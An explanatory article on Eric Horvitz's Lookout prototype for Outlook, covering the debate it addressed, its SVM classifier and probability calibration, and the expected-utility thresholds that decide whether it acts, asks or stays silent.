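# Lookout: deciding by expected utility whether to act, ask or stay silent

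## What Lookout was and the choice it had to make

Lookout was an experimental scheduling assistant that Eric Horvitz and a few colleagues built at Microsoft Research in the late 1990s. It ran on top of Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program. Whenever a user opened a message, Lookout estimated how likely the user was to want to schedule something or look at the calendar. Depending on that estimate, it did the work without asking, asked first, or stayed silent. Horvitz took the rule for choosing among the three from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty.

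In his patent on the method, *Decision-theoretic approach to harnessing text classification for guiding automated action*, Horvitz (2003) imagines an email from Bob that reads "How about lunch on Thursday?" An assistant could add "Lunch with Bob" to Thursday's calendar at noon, because lunch is usually around noon. It could also ask the user first, or stay silent and leave the user to handle the email.

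Any of the three choices can turn out badly. If Lookout creates the calendar entry, it saves several steps for a user who means to accept, but a user who has already turned Bob down by phone has to notice the entry and remove it. Asking first guards against that mistake, but it interrupts users whether they would have said yes or no. Staying silent interrupts nobody, but a user who wants the lunch in the calendar has to enter it by hand.

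That manual work was the reason for the project. In a companion patent, *Systems and methods for directing automated services for messaging and scheduling*, Horvitz and Jacobs (2003) describe a user who reads "Looking forward to seeing you at 2 on Thursday" and must then open the calendar, find Thursday and type in the appointment. They claim, without giving figures, that many people used scheduling programs sparingly or not at all because of these steps.

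The prototype acted less drastically than the patent's example suggests. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz's 1999 paper on the system, explains that Lookout opened the calendar, filled in an appointment form with its guesses, and left the user to correct and save it. A wrong guess therefore took some of the user's attention and left them a window to close, which is much less harmful than a false appointment that nobody notices.

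### A research prototype

Horvitz led the project, and Andy Jacobs, his co-inventor on the companion patent, was the main software engineer. John Platt developed the classifier, which turned the text of a message into a probability, and Mehran Sahami helped with early studies of a different kind of classifier. Horvitz thanks Bill Gates, among others, for comments on the research. Horvitz had earlier worked on Lumière, a Microsoft project on inferring the needs of software users, and the Office Assistant in Office 97 drew on that project.

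Lookout placed an icon in the Windows system tray, the row of icons at the corner of the screen. Users could click it at any time to get help with the open message. In the manual setting, Lookout did nothing until the user clicked. In an automated setting, it opened and filled in Outlook windows by itself and asked questions in ordinary dialog boxes. In a further setting, it asked its questions aloud through an animated character from Microsoft Agent, a package of on-screen figures, and used speech recognition to process the spoken answers.

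Lookout made its debut in a Microsoft television commercial in summer 1998, according to Horvitz's web page for his essay *Uncertainty, Action, and Interaction* (1999). The patent applications followed on April 20, 1999, and in May he presented the paper in Pittsburgh at CHI, a large conference on human–computer interaction. The United States patent office granted the patent by Horvitz and Jacobs in January 2003 and the one by Horvitz alone that April.

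Lookout was apparently never a product, although a national commercial makes it look like one. Horvitz calls it a prototype in the paper. Microsoft Research's page on the commercial, *Lookout System* (1998), describes it as sharing his aspirations for where such systems might go one day. In 2001 Horvitz showed Lookout again in an internal video about research systems, which Microsoft released publicly in 2020 and now includes on its page for *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). Neither page names a product developed from Lookout.

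Microsoft does link another system in the same video to later products. Its *Demonstration of Priorities & Notification Platform (2001)* describes Priorities, which ranked incoming email by urgency, as an ancestor of Outlook Mobile Manager and Outlook's Focus Inbox. Much later, a different scheduling assistant from Microsoft Research did reach customers. Microsoft Research's *Calendar.help* dates that project to 2015, describes it as a joint release with the Outlook team, and doesn't mention Lookout. People started that assistant themselves by copying it in on an email, so it avoided Lookout's hardest problem. Microsoft's accounts give no reason to think that Lookout's code or methods ended up in Outlook, though some may have done so unannounced.

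### The argument between Maes and Shneiderman

Horvitz meant Lookout to contribute to a debate that had divided researchers in human–computer interaction. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory built software agents, programs that learn a person's habits and interests and act on their behalf without waiting for a command. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland defended direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982. It means that people operate software themselves by clicking, dragging and typing, without the software guessing what they want. They see each result at once and can reverse it. Maes and Shneiderman debated in public in January 1997 and again in March, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) gives excerpts from both debates.

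Maes expected people with too much to do to delegate tasks to software, as they already did to students or personal assistants. Twenty years earlier, she said, a computer held only what its owner had put there, and nothing changed unless the owner changed it. The web, however, changed all the time, and nobody had organised it. People also relied on computers for more and more tasks, and the typical user was no longer a trained professional. Maes didn't think a better interface would remove the need to delegate. Even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she said, she still wouldn't fix it. Kasbah, one of her group's agents, bought and sold second-hand goods. An owner could tell it to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9, and keep the price high until the two months allowed for the sale were nearly over.

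Maes also limited her claim in a way that matters for Lookout. She thought it would be very hard to make agents that are always right, so she worked on problems where a mistake does little harm. If an agent recommends an uninteresting web page, the user loses almost nothing.

Shneiderman's central concern was responsibility. He argued that people will take responsibility for what they do with a computer when they can predict what it will do and feel in control of it. He said that operators in aircraft cockpits and nuclear control rooms tend to switch off automation when they cannot tell what it will do next, even if it might have helped them. ACM (1997), the computing society that announced the March debate, summarized another argument for his side, that most people want a sense of accomplishment and get it from doing the work themselves.

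Shneiderman also doubted that an agent could replace a person looking at the data. One of his demonstrations plotted the cases of 4,700 young offenders on a single screen, and some unexpected yellow lines appeared. He and his colleagues first suspected a bug, but when they clicked on the points, they found a group of narcotics cases from one county, all brought in on the same day. He found it hard to see how anyone could program an agent to anticipate a pattern like that.

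An accident with his autofocus camera gave Shneiderman another argument. During the March debate, Maes suggested that the camera was itself a sort of agent. Alan Wexelblat was using it to photograph the event and did not know that it focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, so almost all of his pictures showed a sharp poster behind blurred speakers. Shneiderman concluded that agents do not always do what people expect and that using one well takes some knowledge. He divided the blame among himself, Wexelblat and the manufacturer.

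None of this tested one approach against the other. Maes observed that she and Shneiderman were talking about different problems, since his examples had professional users and well-organised data, while hers had casual users and the web. Shneiderman closed by calling for studies of real people doing real tasks.

Maes and Shneiderman also disagreed less than the billing suggested. Maes said that agents were not an alternative to direct manipulation, since the user still needs a good interface and must be able to bypass the agent. She imagined adding an agent to Shneiderman's film-search program to highlight the parts of the display most likely to interest the viewer. Shneiderman conceded "half a point". He welcomed adaptive software that works out of sight, as in a car engine that adjusts itself while the driver presses the pedal, provided the behaviour that people see stays predictable. An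 audience member asked whether the future might combine their two approaches.

### Horvitz's proposal

By 1997, both sides could imagine combining their approaches. The published excerpts contain no rule for when the agent should step in, and Horvitz set out to provide one.

Microsoft, where Horvitz worked, was leaning towards agents. In *Speech Transcript*, Rashid (1998), its vice president for research, predicted that people would come to work through an intelligent agent instead of manipulating applications directly, because software was growing too complex for them. Horvitz was more even-handed in the CHI paper, warning designers both against using complicated reasoning to make up for a bad interface and against sticking to direct manipulation where automation could save real work. He listed common faults of agents, including poor guesses about what users want, too little thought about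 the costs and benefits of acting, bad timing, and too few ways for users to steer or correct the result. In response, he proposed twelve design principles and used Lookout to illustrate them.

Email and calendars suited the purpose. A calendar is an orderly display of the kind Shneiderman liked, and Outlook already let people work on it directly. The messages that lead to appointments are free text from other people, closer to the disorder Maes had in mind. Lookout added an automated service to Outlook, and users who ignored it could go on using the program as before.

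Lookout meets Shneiderman's objection about control fairly well, since the user could call it, dismiss it or edit its work, and had the last word on what went into the calendar. It does less well on predictability, because whether it stepped in depended on a calculated probability, and with further training it might respond differently to the same sort of message. Horvitz partly addressed this by letting users set how high the probability had to be before Lookout asked or acted. In the manual setting, they could also have a red check mark appear on the icon whenever Lookout would have acted, so they could learn what it would do before trusting it. The talking character, which was optional, is the feature most open to Shneiderman's objections. He thought that human-like figures deceive users and weaken their sense of responsibility, and Maes agreed with him that the most successful agents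 so far had been practically invisible.

### The terms

In a *mixed-initiative interface*, either the user or the system may take the next step towards the user's goal. Lookout might respond to Bob's message by opening the calendar at noon on Thursday, and the user might then move the lunch to one o'clock and save it. The user might instead click the icon before Lookout has offered anything.

The *goal probability* is the system's estimate, from 0 to 1, that the user has a certain goal, given the evidence. For Lookout, the goal was to schedule something or see the calendar, and the evidence was the message. Horvitz's patent gives "Good luck, Bob, on your new venture" as a message that should score low, and the announcement of a departmental meeting at 5 p.m. on October 23 as one that should score high. The text is only a clue to what the reader wants, because a message can be entirely about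 a meeting that the reader doesn't plan to attend.

A *utility* is a number from 0 to 1 for how good an outcome is for the user. An outcome combines what the system did with what the user wanted, so opening the calendar has a high utility if the user wanted it and a low one if not. These values are a matter of judgment. Lookout came with defaults, and users could enter their own.

The system has to choose before it is clear which of the two outcomes will follow, so it averages their utilities, weighting each by its probability. This average is the option's *expected utility*. Suppose, with invented figures, that opening the calendar has a utility of 1 if the user wants it and 0.2 if not. At a goal probability of 0.5, the expected utility is 0.6, and at 0.75 it is 0.8. The system also calculates the expected utilities of asking and staying silent, then takes the option with the highest.

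Opening the calendar looks better as the goal probability rises, and staying silent normally looks worse. The probability at which the two are equally good is a *threshold*, above which acting is the better choice. When Lookout can also ask, there are usually two thresholds, one between silence and asking and another between asking and acting. Horvitz's patent uses 0.4 and 0.7 as an illustration. With those values, Lookout would ask if it estimated a 0.6 probability that the user wanted to add lunch with Bob to the calendar.

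## How Lookout estimated what the user wanted

When the user opened a message or switched to its window, Lookout passed the header, subject line and body to a classifier, which calculated the goal probability. If that probability was high enough, Lookout then searched for a date and time.

Horvitz covers the classifier in a few paragraphs of the CHI paper. Most of the detail comes from his three patents on the method, two of them with Andy Jacobs. Patents describe "embodiments", versions of an invention that the inventors want to protect whether or not anyone has built them. The Lookout prototype therefore may or may not have used the features and learning rules that appear only in the patents.

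### Two classes of message

Lookout's classifier chose between two classes. Horvitz worded the first as "User will wish to schedule or review a calendar for this email", and the second was that the user will not. These classes concern what a reader is about to want, whereas text classifiers normally sort documents by subject, for example by picking out news stories about grain.

In the patents, Horvitz first defines the probability as the chance that a text relates to a task such as scheduling, and later as the chance that the user's goal is to act on the text, without distinguishing the two. For "Good luck, Bob", both definitions give a low probability, since the message contains no proposal and few readers would want their calendar after reading it.

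The two definitions can give different probabilities for the announcement of the departmental meeting on October 23. The announcement is plainly about scheduling, so under the first definition its probability should be close to 1. Under the second, the probability depends on the reader. A member of the department who hasn't heard about the meeting probably wants it in the calendar. Someone who entered it last week doesn't, and neither does someone who received the announcement only for information. A classifier that uses only the words has to assign the same probability for all of these readers, because they all received the same text.

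### The features

Before a classifier can score a message, a program has to break the message into features, which here are mostly yes-or-no facts such as whether the word "lunch" occurs. A collection of email contains far too many different words to use them all. Dumais, Platt and colleagues (1998), in *Inductive Learning Algorithms and Representations for Text Categorization*, the study that Horvitz cites for his methods, describe how they cut the list down. They dropped words that occurred in only one document, then ranked the rest by mutual information, which measures how much the presence or absence of a word reveals about the class:

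MI(x, c) = Σ P(x, c) log [ P(x, c) / (P(x) P(c)) ]

The sum covers the four combinations of whether the word is present and whether the document is in the class. If a word is equally common in both classes, every fraction equals 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the word doesn't help tell the classes apart. For scheduling, "the" would score near zero, and "lunch" would presumably score well above zero.

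Words such as "let's" and "meet" mean more together than apart, so Horvitz and Jacobs propose seeding the selection with phrases people use to arrange things, including "let's meet", "get together" and "get lunch". Horvitz adds a pattern, "how would [DAY] be", where [DAY] can be any day of the week. Other features are broader, such as whether the message names a day or mentions a time, and some are combinations, such as a mentioned time together with the word "at". These let the classifier treat "5 P.M." and "2:30" as the same kind of evidence, even if one never occurred in training.

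Other features in the patents concern the people involved. Horvitz suggests that a message to the user alone is more likely to lead to an appointment than one to a large group, and that a manager's message about a meeting, sent to the user or a small group, is more likely to do so than the same message from someone else in the organisation. Horvitz and Jacobs also list the message's length, whether it has the user's first name at the top, and whether it uses the past or future tense. These features could help distinguish between some readers of the departmental announcement, but they wouldn't help with the person who has already entered the meeting in their calendar, unless the program also checked it.

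It is uncertain how many of these features the prototype used. In the CHI paper, Horvitz mentions the header and "custom-tailored, task-specific" text features but doesn't list them. The best evidence comes from Priorities, the same group's system for ranking email by urgency. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013), a 1999 conference paper that went online much later, describes a very similar list for Priorities and explains that the software looked up senders in Microsoft's organisational hierarchy. The list includes past-tense phrases such as "meeting went", which mark a message that is about a meeting but leaves nothing to schedule. Since the group built such features at about the same time, it is plausible that Lookout had some of them too.

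### Naive Bayes and the support vector machine

Horvitz tried two kinds of classifier. The early studies used naive Bayes, which starts from the share of each class in the training messages and adjusts it for every feature. As an invented example, suppose "lunch" occurs in 20% of relevant messages and 2% of irrelevant ones. Finding it multiplies the odds of relevance by ten. If "Thursday" occurs in 30% of relevant messages and 10% of irrelevant ones, finding it triples the odds. If the starting odds are even and we ignore all other features, a message with both words has 30 to 1 odds of being relevant, a probability of 0.97.

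The method is naive because it multiplies these factors as if the features were independent within each class, which words in real messages are not. Suppose "October" and "23" are each five times as common in relevant messages, but almost always occur together. Once the classifier has counted "October", finding "23" adds almost no evidence, yet naive Bayes multiplies the odds by five again and raises the probability from 0.83 to 0.96. Dumais and colleagues admit that the assumption is generally false for words, but still find the method "surprisingly effective". The error often does no harm when a program only has to pick the more likely class, but it matters more for Lookout, which needed the probability itself.

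For the version in the CHI paper, Horvitz adopted a linear support vector machine, or SVM, with a fast training method by John Platt. A linear SVM gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features that are present and subtracts a constant:

f = w · x − b

Here x is the list of features, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, w is the list of weights, and b is the constant. With invented weights, the departmental announcement might get 0.8 for "meeting", 0.7 for a time, 0.6 for a date and −0.3 for going to a large group. If b is 1.0, its score is 0.8. With the same b, "Good luck, Bob" might get −0.4 for "luck" and 0.3 for going to one person, so its score is −1.1.

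Training treats each message as a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and finds the weights for the flat boundary that separates relevant from irrelevant messages with the widest possible gap. Smaller weights mean a wider gap, so training minimizes ½|w|² while keeping y(w · x − b) at 1 or more for every training message, where y is 1 for relevant messages and −1 for irrelevant ones. Since some messages usually fall on the wrong side of any boundary, a common variant allows this at a penalty. Unlike naive Bayes, an SVM sets all its weights together, so it can divide the weight for the date between "October" and "23".

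Horvitz doesn't report how the SVM and naive Bayes compared on Lookout's task. Dumais and colleagues compared them on 12,902 Reuters news stories, using 9,603 for training and 3,299 for testing. They measured precision, the share of stories assigned to a category that belonged in it, and recall, the share of stories belonging to a category that the classifier found. For the ten largest categories, the average of precision and recall was 92.0% for the SVM and 81.5% for naive Bayes. Over all 118 categories, the averages were 87.0% for the SVM and 75.2% for naive Bayes.

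This is good evidence for choosing the SVM, but it overstates how much the method alone contributed, because the SVM had 300 features per category and naive Bayes only 50. Dumais and colleagues chose those numbers because they worked well on validation data, but did not search thoroughly for the best ones. The categories were also subjects like grain and interest rates, which are probably easier to recognise in a text than a reader's intentions. Dumais and colleagues thought even 92% precision might not be enough to let software delete important email without asking a person first.

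The SVM was also fast enough to score every message the user opened. On a 266 MHz Pentium II, an ordinary computer of the time, it took less than two seconds of processor time to learn a large news category and less than two milliseconds to classify a story.

### The training set and what came after it

In the CHI paper, Horvitz reports first training the then-current version of Lookout on about 1,000 messages, roughly 500 relevant and 500 irrelevant. The patents also mention 500 of each, but only as an example, so the paper is better evidence. Horvitz doesn't say whose messages they were or who judged their relevance. If colleagues sorted the messages by reading them, the labels recorded what a message was about, or what its reader would probably want, not what anyone had done with it.

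Lookout continued to learn from its user's behaviour. It saved a message as relevant if the user opened the calendar or scheduled something within a set time, and it saved irrelevant messages too. Users could choose when Lookout retrained on the saved messages.

Horvitz and Jacobs (2003), in *Learning by observing a user's activity*, give fuller rules, again as possible embodiments. A message becomes a negative case if the user never does any scheduling after it, or if Lookout offers help and the user cancels at once. It becomes a positive case if Lookout stays silent and the user opens the calendar by hand. Learning can continue while the automated help is switched off, so a cautious user could let the classifier adapt before allowing it to act. The program might keep all old cases or drop them after a certain age. It might retrain in the background, when the user quits, on a schedule, or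 after a given number of new messages.

This method spares users from labelling their mail, but their behaviour is an unreliable label. Someone may read "Good luck, Bob" and then open the calendar because a caller wants an appointment, and Lookout would save the message as relevant. A shorter time window would prevent some of these mistakes, but if a user read Bob's lunch invitation at nine and entered it in the calendar at eleven, Lookout would save the invitation as irrelevant.

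Cancellations are ambiguous as well. A user may dismiss the help because Lookout picked the wrong Thursday, or because a colleague has just walked in. Lookout also recognised the spoken refusal "not now", which doesn't necessarily mean that the user doesn't want to schedule anything. Under the patent's rule, an immediate cancellation counts as evidence that the user didn't want help with the message, whatever the reason.

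Missing positive cases may be the most serious problem. Horvitz and Jacobs most wanted to help people who rarely used their scheduling programs. These users would seldom open the calendar after reading an invitation, so Lookout would save many invitations as irrelevant and could learn to stay silent with them. Asking now and then would correct this, since a yes would show that the user wanted to use the calendar but had been put off by the manual steps. But Lookout asks only if the estimated probability that the user wants help is high enough, and the wrongly labelled invitations lower that estimate.

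### Turning a score into a probability

An SVM score isn't a probability. The announcement's invented score of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance that the user wants help, and "Good luck, Bob" scored below zero, which a probability can't be. A program that only sorts messages by relevance could use these scores unchanged. Lookout had to weigh the benefit of correct help against the annoyance of unwanted help, which required estimating how likely each was.

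The probabilities therefore have to be calibrated, meaning that the user should want the calendar for about 70% of the messages to which Lookout gives 0.7. If the true share is 40%, Lookout will interrupt users as though they wanted help with most of these messages, when they don't. The expected-utility rule can't detect this error because it takes the probability as given.

Platt (1999) proposed a remedy in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*. One first trains the SVM as usual, then fits an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid, that converts each score f into a probability:

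p = 1 / (1 + exp(Af + B))

A is normally negative, so higher scores give higher probabilities, and its size determines how steeply the curve rises. B moves the curve left or right. With A at −2 and B at 0, again invented values, the announcement's score of 0.8 becomes a probability of 0.83, and the score of −1.1 for "Good luck, Bob" becomes 0.10.

The fitting procedure chooses A and B so that the curve gives high probabilities to the messages labelled relevant and low ones to the rest. Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, write the quantity to be minimised as

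−Σ [ t log p + (1 − t) log(1 − p) ]

where the sum runs over the training examples and t is the target for each. The obvious targets would be 1 and 0, but Platt pulled them in slightly to keep the curve from becoming too certain. With N₊ positive and N₋ negative examples, the targets are (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) and 1/(N₋ + 2). For 500 of each, that makes 0.998 and 0.002.

Lin and colleagues also found flaws in the pseudo-code that Platt published for the fit, including a bug that made the program reuse a single target for every example. After correcting the bug, they compared his procedure with their own on two data sets. Both reached the same result on one, but on the other Platt's caused hundreds of numerical overflow errors on average and ended with a slightly worse fit. Even if Lookout used similar code, these flaws would probably have mattered less than the choice of training messages.

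In the CHI paper, Horvitz says only that the SVM procedure outputs a likelihood and doesn't mention the sigmoid, but Lookout very likely used it. Dumais and colleagues, whom he cites, fitted a sigmoid to their SVM's output. Horvitz and Platt were also among the inventors of a Microsoft patent filed in June 1998, *Methods and apparatus for classifying text and for building a text classifier* (Dumais, Heckerman and colleagues, 2001), which claims the same step with targets based on the training counts. For Priorities, Horvitz and colleagues say they used Platt's method.

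### When most mail is irrelevant

A sigmoid that is well calibrated on the training messages can be badly wrong on a real inbox. Half of Lookout's initial training messages were relevant, whereas most people presumably want their calendar for far fewer than half of the messages they open.

Horvitz doesn't give the true share, but suppose it is 10%. Of 1,000 opened messages, 100 are relevant and 900 are not. In a training set that is half relevant and half irrelevant, a probability of 0.7 means that relevant messages get that score 7/3 times as often as irrelevant ones. Say that 7% of relevant messages and 3% of irrelevant ones get it. That makes 7 relevant messages and 27 irrelevant ones. The user wants help with 7 of these 34 messages, so Lookout should have given them a probability of about 0.21 instead of 0.7.

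The same correction works for any probability p from a half-and-half training set and any true share s of relevant mail:

corrected p = ps / [ ps + (1 − p)(1 − s) ]

| Probability from half-and-half training | If 5% of mail is relevant | If 10% | If 20% | If 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.90 |

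The formula assumes that the training messages are typical of their classes. If the 500 irrelevant messages had been mostly obvious ones, such as newsletters, the classifier would have been trained on few messages that mention dates but call for no appointment, and its probabilities would also have been wrong for that reason.

With the patent's illustrative thresholds of 0.4 and 0.7, Lookout would open the calendar for the departmental announcement at its uncorrected probability of 0.83. If 10% of mail is relevant, the corrected probability is about 0.35, and Lookout should stay silent. A message would need an uncorrected probability of about 0.86 for its corrected probability to reach 0.4, and about 0.95 for it to reach 0.7.

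Neither the CHI paper nor any of the three Lookout patents mentions a correction for this, and Horvitz reports no test of calibration. Platt's adjusted targets don't supply a correction, because they depend on the numbers of positive and negative training examples and not on the mail in the inbox. Horvitz may have made a correction without describing it, or he may have chosen default utilities that kept Lookout quiet enough in practice.

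The published tests of Priorities don't answer the question either. Horvitz and colleagues trained that classifier on about 1,500 messages, split roughly equally between high and low priority, and tested it on 250 messages of each kind that a user had picked from a large inbox. Because the test set was balanced too, it couldn't reveal errors caused by training on balanced data. They also compared the system's urgency ratings with those one of them gave to 200 messages he had received over three days. The correlation was 0.9, which is impressive for real mail, though it comes from one person who had helped to build the system. But a correlation can be high even if every estimate is far too large, as long as the urgent messages still score above the rest.

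Lookout's continued learning may have reduced the problem. If the program added 1,000 messages from an inbox where 10% were relevant, 600 of its 2,000 cases, or 30%, would be relevant. After retraining, a message that had scored 0.7 would score about 0.5, which is closer to 0.21 but still much too high. Dropping the old cases would bring the mix nearer to the user's real mail. These improvements depend on Lookout saving ordinary irrelevant messages in their natural proportion, and on the labels being right.

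Users could also compensate by setting the thresholds themselves. Someone who found Lookout too eager could raise them until unwanted windows became rare. This works even with badly calibrated probabilities, provided that relevant messages usually score higher than irrelevant ones. But if a user enters utilities instead, Lookout calculates the thresholds from those utilities and compares the thresholds with a probability that may be more than three times too high.

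## The expected-utility rule and its two thresholds

Calculating Lookout's two thresholds from the utilities takes only basic algebra. The easiest case to start with is an assistant that can act or stay silent but can't ask.

### Acting or staying silent

The user either has the goal, G, or doesn't, ¬G. The assistant either acts, A, or doesn't, ¬A. That makes four possible outcomes, and Horvitz gives each one a utility:

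| | User wants the calendar (G) | User doesn't (¬G) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant acts (A) | u(A,G): the right form appears without any effort | u(A,¬G): an unwanted window covers the screen |
| Assistant does nothing (¬A) | u(¬A,G): the user makes the entry by hand | u(¬A,¬G): the user reads on undisturbed |

Write p for the goal probability p(G|E). The expected utilities of the two options are

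eu(A) = p u(A,G) + (1 − p) u(A,¬G)

eu(¬A) = p u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) u(¬A,¬G)

On a graph with p along the bottom, each of these is a straight line. The line for acting starts on the left at u(A,¬G), where the user certainly doesn't want the calendar, and ends on the right at u(A,G), where the user certainly does. The line for silence runs from u(¬A,¬G) to u(¬A,G). Horvitz calls the probability at which they cross p*. At that point the two expressions are equal, and collecting the terms gives

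p* [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)] = (1 − p*) [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)]

The first bracket is the benefit of acting for a user who wants help, B. The second is the cost of acting for a user who doesn't, C. Solving for p* gives

p* = C / (C + B)

In the CHI paper, Horvitz explains how to find p* but leaves the last step to the reader. He had already published that step in a 1991 conference paper that went online much later (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013). That paper, *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, derives the same formula for a program that helps with medical diagnosis.

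If an unwanted calendar is as bad as a wanted one is good, C equals B and the threshold is 0.5. If the unwanted calendar is three times as bad, the threshold is 0.75. If it does no harm, the threshold is 0 and the assistant may as well open the calendar for every message.

The formula uses only differences within a column of the table. It compares how much acting helps a user who wants the calendar with how much acting bothers a user who doesn't. Nobody has to decide whether getting the right help is better or worse than reading a message in peace.

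### Adding the question

Lookout could also ask the user, which Horvitz calls dialog, D. This adds two outcomes, one where the user wants the calendar and is asked first, with utility u(D,G), and one where the user doesn't want it and is asked needlessly, with utility u(D,¬G). Horvitz doesn't say what these utilities include, but they presumably cover everything that follows the question. A user who wants the calendar has to listen and say yes before it opens, and one who doesn't has to say no.

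The expected utility of asking has the same form as the other two:

eu(D) = p u(D,G) + (1 − p) u(D,¬G)

Horvitz expects the line for asking to be flatter than the line for acting. Asking is seldom the best choice in hindsight, but it is never very bad. A needless question usually bothers people less than a needless action, so u(D,¬G) is above u(A,¬G). People who want the calendar would usually rather have it straight away, so u(D,G) is below u(A,G).

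The lower threshold is the probability at which silence and asking have equal expected utility:

p*(¬A,D) = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(D,¬G)] / { [u(¬A,¬G) − u(D,¬G)] + [u(D,G) − u(¬A,G)] }

The upper threshold is where asking and acting are equal:

p*(D,A) = [u(D,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / { [u(D,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(D,G)] }

Each threshold is again the loss to an uninterested user divided by the sum of that loss and the gain to an interested user. If Lookout asks instead of staying silent, an uninterested user gets a needless question, and an interested user is saved the manual work, minus the effort of answering. If it acts instead of asking, an uninterested user gets an unwanted window instead of an unwanted question, and an interested user is spared the question.

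The description in Horvitz's patent puts asking between the two thresholds, as the algebra requires. Claims 10 and 22 mistakenly put automatic action there, because they refer to the options by number and automatic action is the middle one in the numbering. A program that followed those claims literally would act at moderate confidence and ask at the highest confidence.

### A worked example

Horvitz doesn't give Lookout's default utilities, so the values below are invented to produce the patent's illustrative thresholds of 0.4 and 0.7. Lookout's real defaults may have been quite different.

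| | User wants the calendar | User doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Ask | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Stay silent | 0.4 | 1.0 |

At the lower threshold, the choice is between silence and asking. Asking loses 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 in utility if the action is unwanted and gains 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 if it is wanted, so the threshold is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4. At the upper threshold, the choice is between asking and acting. Acting without asking loses 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 if the action is unwanted and gains 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3 if it is wanted, so the threshold is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3) = 0.7.

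The expected utilities at a few probabilities are:

| Goal probability | Act | Ask | Stay silent | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.88 | silence |
| 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.76 | silence or asking |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.64 | asking |
| 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.58 | asking or acting |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.46 | acting |

Suppose Bob's lunch invitation gets a probability of 0.6. Acting and staying silent then both have an expected utility of 0.64, so an assistant that couldn't ask would have no reason to prefer either. This probability is p*, since C is 0.9 and B is 0.6, and C/(B + C) = 0.6. Asking has an expected utility of 0.74. Its advantage over the better of the other two options is largest at p* and shrinks as the probability rises or falls, reaching zero at 0.4 and 0.7.

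Asking has only a small lead, 0.10. If the animated character annoys the user, both dialog utilities might fall by that amount, to 0.6 and 0.7. The two thresholds then meet at a probability of 0.6, where all three options have an expected utility of 0.64. At every other probability, either silence or action is better than asking, so Lookout never gains by asking. Whether questions are useful at all therefore depends on fairly small differences in how annoying they are.

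If the dialog utilities fall further, the formulas give misleading answers. With a drop of 0.15, the thresholds are in reverse order, with the one between silence and asking at 0.7 and the one between asking and acting at 0.55. A program that only checked whether a message was above the threshold for action would open the calendar at a probability of 0.57, although staying silent has the higher expected utility. The program can avoid this by comparing the three expected utilities directly, or by ignoring the option of asking and using p* alone. Horvitz's graph shows the usual case, in which the thresholds are in the right order, and he doesn't discuss the reversed case.

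### How circumstances move the thresholds

The utilities, and so the thresholds, can change for the same user from one time to another, and Horvitz gives several examples. If the user is concentrating on other work, an unwanted window is worse than usual, and the probability needed for action goes up. A larger screen lowers that probability because the window is less of a nuisance when it doesn't have to cover what the user is looking at. The probability needed is also lower when the user is in a hurry, because the user then loses more if the assistant fails to help.

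With the values of the example, these changes look as follows:

| Situation | Changed utilities | Between silence and asking | Between asking and acting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting values | none | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| User deep in other work | u(A,¬G) = 0 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Same, and questions also annoy more | u(A,¬G) = 0, u(D,¬G) = 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| User rushed | u(¬A,G) = 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
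| Larger screen | u(A,¬G) = 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

Horvitz changes one utility at a time, so each change moves only the threshold whose formula contains that utility. Hurry changes u(¬A,G), which doesn't affect the choice between asking and acting, so it moves only the lower threshold.

Someone who is concentrating probably minds questions too, and the third row of the table includes this. Lookout would now stay silent up to 0.57, as one would expect, but the upper threshold falls to 0.67, slightly below where it started. At 0.68, Lookout would ask an idle user but open the calendar for a busy one without asking, because the busy user also dislikes the question and will probably want the calendar anyway.

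Horvitz gives these cases as examples of what can matter. He doesn't claim that the prototype measured how rushed a user was or adjusted its thresholds to screen size.

The kind of action the assistant takes matters at least as much as the circumstances. A utility of 0.1 for an unwanted action would suit a false appointment that the user may not notice. If the prototype's unwanted form should be rated 0.5 instead, the upper threshold drops from 0.7 to 0.5, and the range in which Lookout should ask shrinks to between 0.4 and 0.5. The formula thus supports Maes's preference for problems in which mistakes do little harm, since the assistant can then act on much weaker evidence.

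### Where the utilities come from

Users could replace Lookout's default utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that someone who sets a threshold is still assuming something about how good or bad the outcomes are, even if they haven't thought about it.

Two thresholds are easier to set than six utilities and are all the program needs from one message to the next, but they contain less information. Suppose a user sets them at 0.4 and 0.7, then unplugs the microphone, so that Lookout can't receive an answer. The program now needs p*, which could be anywhere between those two values, depending on utilities the user never entered. Lookout also can't calculate how far to raise a threshold when the user is busy, because the thresholds don't specify how bad an unwanted window normally is. A user who wanted different behaviour in different circumstances would have to set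 the thresholds separately for each.

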